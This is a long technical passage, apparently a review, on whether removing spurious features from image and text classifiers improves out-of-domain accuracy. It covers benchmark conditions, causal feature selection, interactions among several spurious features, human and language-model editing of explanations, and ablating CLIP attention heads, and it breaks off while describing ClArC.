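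The line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy explained 99.7% of the variance for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on a newly collected version of it. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line but rarely off it. An edit that removes a useful spurious feature should move the model off the line, by lowering ID accuracy and raising OOD accuracy.

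The bird example shows when that is possible. Take a set of classifiers that follow the background on a random fraction $t$ of inputs and the bill on the rest. Then

$$\text{ID accuracy}=0.8+0.15\,t,\qquad \text{OOD accuracy}=0.8+(q-0.8)\,t.$$

Plotting accuracy in the new domain against ID accuracy gives a line with slope $(q-0.8)/0.15$. At $q=0.9$ the slope is about +0.67, so classifiers that rely more on the background are more accurate in both domains. At $q=0.5$ the slope is −2, so each point of ID accuracy gained by following the background lowers accuracy in the new domain by two points. The slope changes sign at $q=0.8$, and removing the background feature raises accuracy in the new domain when $q$ is below that value.

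Real models also differ in how well they detect the core feature. If every classifier followed the background equally often and differed only in how well it recognised bills, the line would rise at any value of $q$. A rising line can therefore mean that the spurious link still holds, or that the tested models differ mainly in other respects.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of the line. Inputs $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. In the new domain, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of $\Delta$,

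$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, classifiers that score 80% and 95% in training fall to about 72% and 88%, so the better one stays better. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the classifier uses.

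A reversed background is a different kind of shift. Classifiers tend to learn to rely on the background from the training data, and the new domain changes that same feature, so the shift is no longer independent of what they learned. The theory allows for this, since the relation can fail when an adversary who knows the models chooses $\Delta$.

### Which benchmarks can reward removal?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks can't measure the benefit of removing spurious correlations because their test data don't penalise models for using them. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says that removal helps only if the spurious correlation reverses outside the training distribution or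 its signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the bird example, the signal is weak enough when $q$ is below 0.8, so removal still doesn't help if $q$ drops only from 0.95 to 0.9.

Salaudeen and colleagues show that when the condition holds, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but most of the existing benchmarks they checked do have one. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, reports that these include many image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS. It illustrates the danger of relying on a spurious feature with a classifier of collapsed lungs that relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The classifier can miss the disease on X-rays taken before treatment, when there is no tube.

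The benchmarks described in the previous section can be sorted by this rule:

| Benchmark and score | Spurious link in the test data | Can removal raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, reversed domain | Colour goes with the label 10% of the time, against 90% and 80% in training | Yes |
| Spawrious, hard version with one usual background per breed | Every breed has a background that went with another breed | Yes |
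| Waterbirds, plain average over test images | Background matches the bird half the time | Yes |
| Waterbirds, average weighted by training groups | Background matches the bird about 95% of the time | Only if the core feature is even more reliable |
| DomainBed's natural image sets and most of WILDS | Usually unknown, since the images have no label for the feature | Uncertain |

The two Waterbirds rows use the same images, so whether a benchmark meets the condition depends on the score as well as the data. An average over domains can also hide a failure. For example, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports poor accuracy for standard methods on Coloured MNIST's reversed domain. An edit that removes colour should therefore be judged on that domain alone.

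Some shifts don't involve a changed correlation. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) separates correlation shift, as in Coloured MNIST, from diversity shift, which dominates many older datasets. Moving from photographs to sketches is mainly a diversity shift, because the sketches look unlike anything in training. Removing a photographic background feature may do little for accuracy here, since the sketch may have no background.

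Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing the dataset to do so. This would combine the realism of WILDS with the clear reversal of a correlation in Spawrious. They list a few existing datasets that qualify, so the criticism doesn't apply to every benchmark.

If the points don't form a rising line, the cause may not be a spurious feature. Miller and colleagues found a weak correlation when they added equal random noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10, where the line explained only 44% of the variance. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, this rose to 93%. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital, and the variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. An edit tested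 on a single trained model from this dataset could appear to gain or lose many percentage points by chance. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative.

A rising line can also hide examples on which removal would help. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched OOD test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. For example, suppose that 60% of a new domain has $q=0.95$ and the other 40% has $q=0.6$. Overall, $q$ is 0.81, so a clean edit loses one point on average, although it gains 20 points on the second group. Such a search can also collect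 mislabelled or odd images, but the paper reports that the groups it found are semantically coherent.

Even on a benchmark that meets the condition, the possible gain can be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ordinary training on a version of Coloured MNIST with an oracle trained on grey images. With 500 training images, the oracle scored 82.0% on shifted data and ordinary training scored 69.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 93.0% and 90.0%. Removing colour could therefore add about 13 points to the accuracy of the model trained on 500 images but only about three to that of the model trained on 2,000, which probably had enough data to learn the digits' shapes well.

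### Why a correct removal can still lower accuracy

In the bird example, the only harm from removal is the loss of a useful predictor. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, describe another harm in overparameterised models, which have more parameters than they need to fit the training data. Many settings of the parameters fit that data perfectly, and the training method's built-in bias determines which one the model ends up with. Removing a feature changes which setting that is, and so changes the model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

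They analyse this in linear regression without noise, and a two-feature case shows the mechanism. Let the target be $y=2z_1+2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are core features. Every training example has $z_2=0$, so the training data give no information about the weight on $z_2$. Add a spurious feature $s=z_1+z_2$, and suppose training picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

- Without $s$, the model puts weight 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$.
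- With $s$, it splits the work and puts weight 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$.

On a new input with $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$, the true value is 2. The model without $s$ predicts 0, while the model with $s$ predicts 1. Removing $s$ doubles the error from 1 to 2, because $s$ carries some information about a core feature that the model never learned to use. If instead $s=z_1-z_2$, the model with $s$ predicts −1, and removing $s$ reduces the error from 3 to 2. The training data are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether removing $s$ will raise or lower the error.

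The example compares two separately trained models. Ablating $s$ in the model that already uses it also leaves the weight on $z_1$ at 1, half of what is needed even on inputs like those in training. Retraining after the ablation would raise the weight to 2. Accuracy may therefore drop after ablation because the rest of the model has not adjusted to the removal, rather than because the task needed the feature.

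Balancing the data doesn't always prevent the problem. Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when each label occurs equally often with each value of the feature. In such data the feature doesn't predict the label by itself, but the model can still give it some weight in combination with other features. Removal can also lower accuracy more for some groups than for others, and it can make the model more vulnerable to other spurious features. Experiments on CelebA and a dataset of toxic comments indicate that these results extend to nonlinear models.

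They propose robust self-training as a remedy. The original model labels extra unlabelled data, and a model without the spurious feature also learns from those labels. In their experiments, this removed the feature without reducing overall accuracy. It requires extra data and a new round of training, so it is a larger intervention than switching off a feature in a trained model.

### Do causal features generalise better?

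If spurious features make models fail in new domains, keeping only the features that cause the outcome might prevent those failures. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, where each column already has a meaning. The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each has natural domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

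Nastl and Hardt used published research and their own judgement to sort the features by causal role. For diabetes, they classed 4 of the 25 features as clearly causal, including education and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added some that the disease may also affect, such as obesity and physical activity. They classed six features, including high blood pressure, as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes influences them. For each set of features, they trained models ranging from boosted decision trees to neural networks, tuned them on data from the training domains, and tested them in the new domain. The main results required training about 42,000 models.

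Models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains on all 16 tasks, within error bars. On seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Their accuracy also fell significantly more in the new domain than that of the models with all features on seven tasks. It appeared to fall less only on hospital mortality, because there they predicted the most common label. On all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Specialised causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did not beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

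To allow for mistakes in sorting the features, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. A few subsets did significantly better than the full set on ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly, but none did on any other task. Those few all lacked the column for the skill being tested. That column is almost certainly causal, so the one clear gain from removal came from dropping a feature that the causal rule would keep.

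Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal feature sets didn't meet the conditions under which theory predicts an advantage. They re-examined three tasks where the gap between the causal and full sets was largest. Several features labelled causal, such as race in the income task and age in the public health coverage task, had relations to the outcome that changed a lot between domains, while those of many non-causal features hardly changed. They suggest that some labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both feature and outcome. Testing one misclassified feature at a time doesn't rule out either problem, because several labels could be wrong together and choosing different columns can't supply an unmeasured variable.

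They also ran a simulation in which the outcome is $y=ax+s\,b^{\top}r+\text{noise}$, with $x$ the causal feature and $r$ a set of non-causal ones. The strength $s$ was 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the new domain. Using all the features worked better at 1, and using only $x$ worked better at −1. Between these values there is again a break-even point. If $x$ and $r$ are independent, the noise has variance 1, and $V$ is the variance of $b^{\top}r$, the expected squared errors in the new domain are

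$$\text{all features: }1+(1-s)^2V,\qquad \text{only }x:\;1+s^2V.$$

The two are equal at $s=0.5$. For removal to help, the non-causal relation has to lose more than half its strength, but it doesn't have to reverse.

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory. Their simulations also show that the shift must be strong before causal features do better, and they argue that such conditions are unlikely in the kind of tabular data they studied. They add that causal relations can also vary from place to place: smaller classes may improve learning in Tennessee but much less in California. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to interpret the result. If the shifts in these 16 tasks are typical, using all the features is sensible practice, but removing a spurious feature could still raise accuracy where its link to the label reverses.

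Later results are mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on older ones. A version with all the variables did better than the causal version. *CAFE* (2026), a system that builds new features with guidance from an estimated causal graph, kept 91.4–95.2% of its original performance when tested on US census data from other states or a later year. In two of three such shifts, a rival method guided by correlations did worse than the raw features. But *CAFE* uses causality as a soft preference while building features, so its success is not direct evidence for deleting every non-causal feature.

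The study is also only loosely comparable to interpretable edits. In the diabetes task, the strict causal rule discards 21 of 25 features, including high blood pressure. A person judging relevance would hardly call blood pressure irrelevant to diabetes, and would remove far fewer features. The study is good evidence against equating "not a cause" with "spurious", but weaker evidence about removing a single feature unrelated to the task.

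### What happens when there are several spurious features?

Models often rely on more than one spurious feature, and removing one can increase their reliance on another. Li and colleagues (2023) named this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes their finding as a puzzling consequence of correcting only some of the spurious features in a dataset, and notes that there was no theory of when it happens.

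The bird example can be extended to show one way it happens. Suppose the photographs also carry a watermark that points to the correct label 90% of the time in training, independently of the other two features given the label. The best classifier now predicts the sign of

$$1.39\,c+2.94\,s+2.20\,w,$$

where $w$ is the watermark. Any two features outvote the third. After an edit removes the background, the watermark outweighs the bill and decides every case. Before the edit, changing the watermark would have altered the prediction on only 23% of training images, those where bill and background disagree.

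| Data | No edit | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 96.7% | 90% | 80% |
| Background uninformative, watermark still 90% reliable | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Background and watermark both uninformative | 65% | 50% | 80% |

In the second row, removing the background raises accuracy by five points, so the edit looks successful. In the third row, the same edit lowers accuracy by 15 points, although the background was useless in that domain. Removing the watermark as well turns the loss into a gain of 15 points. An experimenter who sees the 15-point loss might conclude that the background was a core feature, when accuracy fell because the edit was incomplete.

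A model's reliance can also spread across features when a new spurious feature appears. In the two-feature example, the background decided every prediction, but once the watermark is available, changing the background alters only 26% of predictions on the training data. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing transformer networks' reliance on several spurious features, speculates that some of its results may have a similar explanation, with a weak feature reducing the model's use of a strong one. It adds that these interactions need further study.

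Waterbirds and Spawrious label only one spurious feature, the background, so they correspond to the second row unless another feature also changes. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same criticism of evaluations in general, that they check whether a model avoids the known spurious features but not whether it now uses features that belong to the task. To detect a switch from one spurious feature to another, an experimenter needs either test data in which a second feature also changes or a direct measurement of how much the edited model responds to that feature.

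## Can people fix a classifier by deleting what its explanations expose?

In three studies published between 2016 and 2022, people read a classifier's explanations and deleted whatever looked irrelevant to the task. The edited classifiers usually became more accurate on data from another source, but only the 2022 study compared people's choices with random deletions. A separate experiment suggests that people often miss a spurious feature when nobody has told them what to look for.

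### Crowd workers delete words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started with a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from internet discussion groups. The classifier was correct on 94.0% of held-out posts, but it relied partly on words unrelated to religion. For example, "Posting", a word from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of these were in the atheism class. To test the classifier on a new domain, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy there was only 57.3%, when guessing would give 50%.

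The explanations came from LIME, a method that the paper introduced. It explains one prediction at a time:

1. Make many altered copies of the document by deleting random words.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words still present, using at most $K$ words.
4. Show those words and their weights as the explanation.

The linear model minimises

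$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is an altered copy of document $x$, $z'$ records which words remain in it, $f(z)$ is the classifier's output and $w$ holds the weights of the words. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers weren't machine learning experts and didn't know that the web pages existed. In the first round, ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked words for deletion. The experimenters retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers, which gave 50 classifiers, and then repeated this step to get 250. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

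Accuracy on the web pages improved, but the paper shows the size of the improvement only in a graph. For comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier after removing many of the unhelpful words themselves. It scored 69.0% on the web pages (the new domain), a gain of about 12 points, and 88.6% on the newsgroup posts (the old domain), a loss of about five.

Repeating the process over three rounds was a good idea because it gave people a chance to catch the switch between spurious features described in the previous section. For example, a classifier retrained without "Posting" may rely more on the name of someone who posted often, and the next worker can find that name in the new explanations.

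The experiment did not include classifiers retrained after the same number of random deletions. It did compare two ways of choosing which posts the workers saw. Posts chosen to cover many important words led to better classifiers than random posts, but they also led workers to delete more words, about 200 compared with 157. The improvement could therefore come from better deletions or from more of them. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete, and 174 of the 200 words were each chosen by at least half of them.

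### Word clouds for a neural network

A neural network's features are usually not single words. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) worked with small convolutional networks that turn a text into 30 features, each a number that responds to phrases of two, three or four words. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with stronger phrases in larger type. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the network's weights favoured, the experimenters disabled the feature.

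To disable features, they added a mask $Q$ to the last layer:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big((W\odot Q)f+b\big).$$

Here $f$ holds the 30 feature values, $W$ the weights, $b$ a constant for each class and $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Every entry in the mask starts at 1, and setting column $i$ to zero disables feature $i$. They then retrained the last layer on the original training data, keeping the features fixed.

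Two experiments tested these edits on new domains. One used the newsgroup posts, now without headers and footers, and Ribeiro and colleagues' web pages. The other trained networks on Amazon reviews of clothing and tested them on reviews of other things. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the results across classes. Each score is an average over three networks.

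| Training data | Test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Mixed product reviews | 0.793 | 0.797 |

On the religion task, the workers' answers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Gregg, which were no use on the web pages. On the clothing task, the answers disabled six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also report a gain on restaurant reviews. They say the gains were small because most features in these networks were already relevant to sentiment.

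The religion result fits the theory of when removal should help, since the score rose where names stopped predicting the label and fell where they still did. But the experimenters did not disable 14 random features for comparison, so the gain could come from removing features of any kind, as in the pruning results of Sazdar and colleagues.

An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer to such a control. Workers rated the features of networks trained on 500 restaurant reviews, and the experimenters disabled the best, middle or worst ten. Macro F1 was 0.732 before the edits. It fell to 0.676 without the best ten features and 0.710 without the middle ten, and it rose to 0.743 without the worst ten. The ratings were therefore informative, although the test reviews came from the same source as the training data. They were less informative for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text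 in both directions, because removing its middle ten features hurt performance more than removing its best ten. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the word clouds may not have accurately represented the LSTM's features.

A feature can also mix relevant and irrelevant patterns. In networks that distinguished surgeons from nurses, one feature responded to "his surgical expertise". Workers mostly judged such features relevant and kept them, although they may have carried gender as well as profession. In networks that detected abusive language, the crowd's edits increased gender bias from 0.232 to 0.303, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the overall false positive rate and the rates for texts about men and about women. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words, bias fell to 0.205, but macro F1 also fell, from 0.783 to 0.743. Even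 a careful reader can't separate the patterns mixed in a feature, because the edit can only keep or remove the whole feature. Marks and colleagues later used human judgement to select SAE latents, which are meant to be less mixed.

### Pruning named concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided the problem of interpreting features by building a classifier from concepts that already had names. They start with a trained image network and a concept vector $c_i$ for each concept. The vector comes either from example images, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, or from the concept's name, which CLIP can convert into a vector. For an image with activation $f(x)$, the score of concept $i$ is

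$$s_i=\frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}.$$

The model then computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each class, $\sum_i w_i s_i+b$, and predicts the class with the highest sum. During training, a penalty keeps most weights small or at zero. To prune a concept from a class, the user sets its weight $w_i$ to zero. A hybrid version adds a second prediction made directly from $f(x)$ to make up for missing concepts. This second prediction can still depend on a pruned concept.

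The test images came from *MetaShift* (2022), a collection of 12,868 sets of natural photographs from 410 classes, with a description of what distinguishes each set and a score for the distance between any two sets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it to construct shifts in which the context of one of five classes changes between training and testing. In one task, every training image of a keyboard also contained a cat, and the test images of keyboards did not.

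In a first experiment, the experimenters knew the spurious concept and pruned it themselves. Across ten tasks, this raised accuracy on the affected class only from 65.6% to 68.6%. When they also scaled up the remaining weights to keep the class's total weight the same, accuracy reached 75.0%. An example with invented numbers shows why scaling matters. Suppose "keyboard" has a weight of 1 on *keys* and 2 on *cat*, and a concept scores 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise.

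| Image and model | Keyboard score |
|---|---|
| Keyboard with cat, original model | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Keyboard without cat, original model | 1 |
| Keyboard without cat, *cat* pruned | 1 |
| Keyboard without cat, *cat* pruned, *keys* scaled up to 3 | 3 |

If another class scores 2 on the image without a cat, pruning alone doesn't correct the mistake, but scaling does. Real concept scores are rarely exactly zero, so pruning alone can have some effect. In the experiment, about two-thirds of the gain came only after the weights were scaled. Nobody tested scaling without pruning, so it isn't clear how much of that two-thirds depended on choosing the right concept.

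Yuksekgonul and colleagues recruited 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers for a user study. For each of nine tasks, participants saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They were asked to remove concepts that might hinder generalisation, but were not told which object was spurious. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per task in about 34 seconds. They did not learn the accuracy until the end.

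The study compared their edits with three alternatives. Random pruning removed the same number of concepts from the same ten. Greedy pruning repeatedly removed the concept whose removal most improved accuracy in the test domain. Fine-tuning trained the model on examples from the test domain. The table shows average accuracy on the affected class.

| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | User pruning | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuning |
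|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Deleting the same number of concepts at random slightly reduced accuracy, which is good evidence that people's choices mattered. Users achieved about 80% of the gain from greedy pruning, which had access to the test domain. All 30 participants improved the average accuracy over the nine tasks, but only eight improved accuracy on every task. With the concepts-only model, user pruning raised accuracy from 52.0% to 78.7% on keyboards without cats, but only from 42.0% to 45.9% on televisions without fireplaces.

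An edit could raise accuracy on one class just by making the model predict that class more often. The overall accuracies suggest this was a minor problem. In a task where the training cars stood in snow, accuracy on cars rose by 16.7 points and overall accuracy by 3.2 points when users pruned the hybrid model. With five classes of equal size, a gain of 16.7 points in one class adds 3.3 points overall, so average accuracy on the other classes barely fell. In the task with forks and tomatoes, accuracy on the other four classes fell by about one point on average.

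The study provides less evidence than its 270 edits might imply, because all 30 people edited the same nine pairs of models and each affected class had about 50 test images. More participants would improve the estimate of how people choose, but would not help determine whether the results hold for other models and shifts.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) shows that removing the right concepts can also reduce accuracy. On Waterbirds, removing background concepts from its own type of concept model raised accuracy by 39.7 points on landbirds over water, but lowered it by 23.2 points on waterbirds over land and 53.2 points on waterbirds over water. A linear concept model dropped to zero accuracy on its two worst groups. Models restricted to bird concepts and retrained did not have this problem. In the edited models, as in the regression example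 of the previous section, the remaining weights had not adjusted to the removal.

### Can people find a feature they don't expect?

Participants in these studies had a good idea of what to look for. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues told workers in the gender experiments not to treat gendered words as evidence for a class, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked participants for concepts that might hinder generalisation. Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens without such a hint, using the planted hospital tag, stripe pattern and background blur described in the first section.

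Alongside the spurious models, which relied on a signal, they trained normal models, which switched to the planted class less than 10% of the time when the signal appeared. They then compared attribution maps using an image similarity score, on which 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for four attribution methods on hand X-rays with a tag:

| Maps compared | Similarity |
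|---|---|
| Spurious model on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on images without a tag | 0.35–0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also partly highlighted it when the model did not, which caused the false alarms. On images without a tag, three of the four methods gave clearly different maps for the two models, with similarities of 0.35–0.39. This is little help in practice, because a user normally has only one of the models. Concept vectors gave fewer false alarms, but when the tag was not on the list of concepts to test, the results for the other concepts did not reveal the problem.

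In the user study from the first section, participants rated whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. They saw attribution maps, concept scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or, as a control, only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

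| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious model. Without the warning, attribution maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious. But 3 is a neutral rating, and people can be uneasy about a model without knowing which feature to delete.

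An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted it. However, snow is easy to see and name, and nearly half the students had thought of it without an explanation. The experimenters also asked the students how they thought the classifier told the animals apart, which encouraged them to look for a cue. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from a second look.

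*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score all types of explanation on the same scale when the signal is unknown. The score could show that an explanation contains enough information to reveal the signal, but people would still have to notice it.

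### People and language models as judges since 2025

Repeats of the word-deletion and word-cloud experiments on newer text classifiers are hard to find. The concept-pruning study has a closer match in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), in which people flagged misleading or unrelated concepts on datasets that included Waterbirds and a MetaShift task with cats and dogs. The paper also automated this feedback with GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old language model at the time. The prompt defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical part of the object and might correlate with the label because of bias in the data. A judge that follows this rule will remove backgrounds whether or not their link to the label holds in the new domain.

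Language models are attractive as judges because people can't read thousands of features. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes each of 4,096 components in the last four layers of CLIP with five concepts. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each description related to background or location, and the method set every component rated 3 or higher to zero. The prompt named the kind of feature to look for, so this tests whether the judge can recognise background concepts, not whether it would have identified the background as the problem.

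Two other projects look for unexpected features. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) look for sounds that recur in the explanations of many predictions, so that a person can check a short list of concepts. In tests with controlled correlations, the method exposed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. *UNMASK* (2026), a system for finding and verifying shortcuts in text classifiers, also tests the language models that do the verifying. For example, it compares their answers with a simple program's on whether a text contains a certain word or more than two commas. A model that gets such questions wrong deserves little trust on less obvious features.

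*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a control that the two text studies lacked. A "teacher", either a person or a second network, accepts or rejects altered images for further training. In the control, the teacher does this at random. If the classifier improves as much with the random teacher, the gain comes from the extra images rather than the teacher's judgement.

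## Can a spurious concept be removed from inside an image model?

A spurious concept can be partly removed from inside an image model. Researchers have made image models less dependent on backgrounds, hair colour and written text by switching off parts of the network, without retraining it. In the largest gain described below, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 25 points, but the background still affected the predictions. Depending on the method, the part removed is an attention head, a direction in the activations, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

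### Switching off attention heads in CLIP

CLIP turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to a caption that fits it. It can therefore classify a photograph without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing the photograph's vector with those of captions such as "An image of a waterbird" and picking the closest.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP that process images with a transformer. This type of network splits an image into patches and moves information between them through units called attention heads. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final image vector is a sum:

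$$M(I)=\sum_{l,h}c^{l,h}(I)+\text{other terms},$$

where $c^{l,h}(I)$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$ for image $I$. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated groups of terms to see which ones mattered. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect on accuracy, which in the ViT-L model leaves 64 heads to interpret.

Since a head's contribution lies in the same space as the captions, text can describe it. Their algorithm, TextSpan, works like this:

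1. Record the head's contribution on many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 short descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, choose the one along whose direction the contributions vary most.
3. Subtract that direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, for example 60.

The first descriptions for one head were "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", while those for another were all shapes. Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked the heads that dealt with geography or setting, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their mean values. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

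| Edit | ViT-B-16 (smallest) | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads ablated, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads ablated | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The edit beat the best random ablation in all three models, which is good evidence that the descriptions identified relevant heads. But in ViT-L, the best random ablation gained 10 points, so the edit's 25-point gain should not all be credited to the interpretation. The edit also raised ViT-L's overall accuracy from 73.1% to 84.2%.

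CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds here, so any link it makes between water and waterbirds comes from photographs on the web. That link is unreliable in the test images, where half of the backgrounds don't match the bird. For each kind of bird, the gap in accuracy between land and water backgrounds measures the background's effect. In ViT-L, the edit cut this gap by about half, from 47 points to 22 for landbirds and from 27 to 14 for waterbirds.

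Some of the remaining effect may come from heads with several roles, since Gandelsman and colleagues found that not every head has a clear role. The edit also removes only direct contributions to the image vector. If a later layer has used the output of a location head, that information stays in the vector.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) extends the approach by looking separately for attention heads that carry the bird's species and heads that carry the background. On Waterbirds, TextSpan's descriptions of the heads matched the roles that the paper's method assigned to them.

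### Projecting out an artefact

An attention head is a ready-made part of the network, but a spurious concept may be spread over many parts. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, instead removed a direction from the activations. The title refers to a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Their framework, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), has three stages:

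1. **Find the artefact.** Compute attribution maps for many images of a class and group similar maps together. A person then inspects unusual groups, such as one in which every map highlights a watermark.
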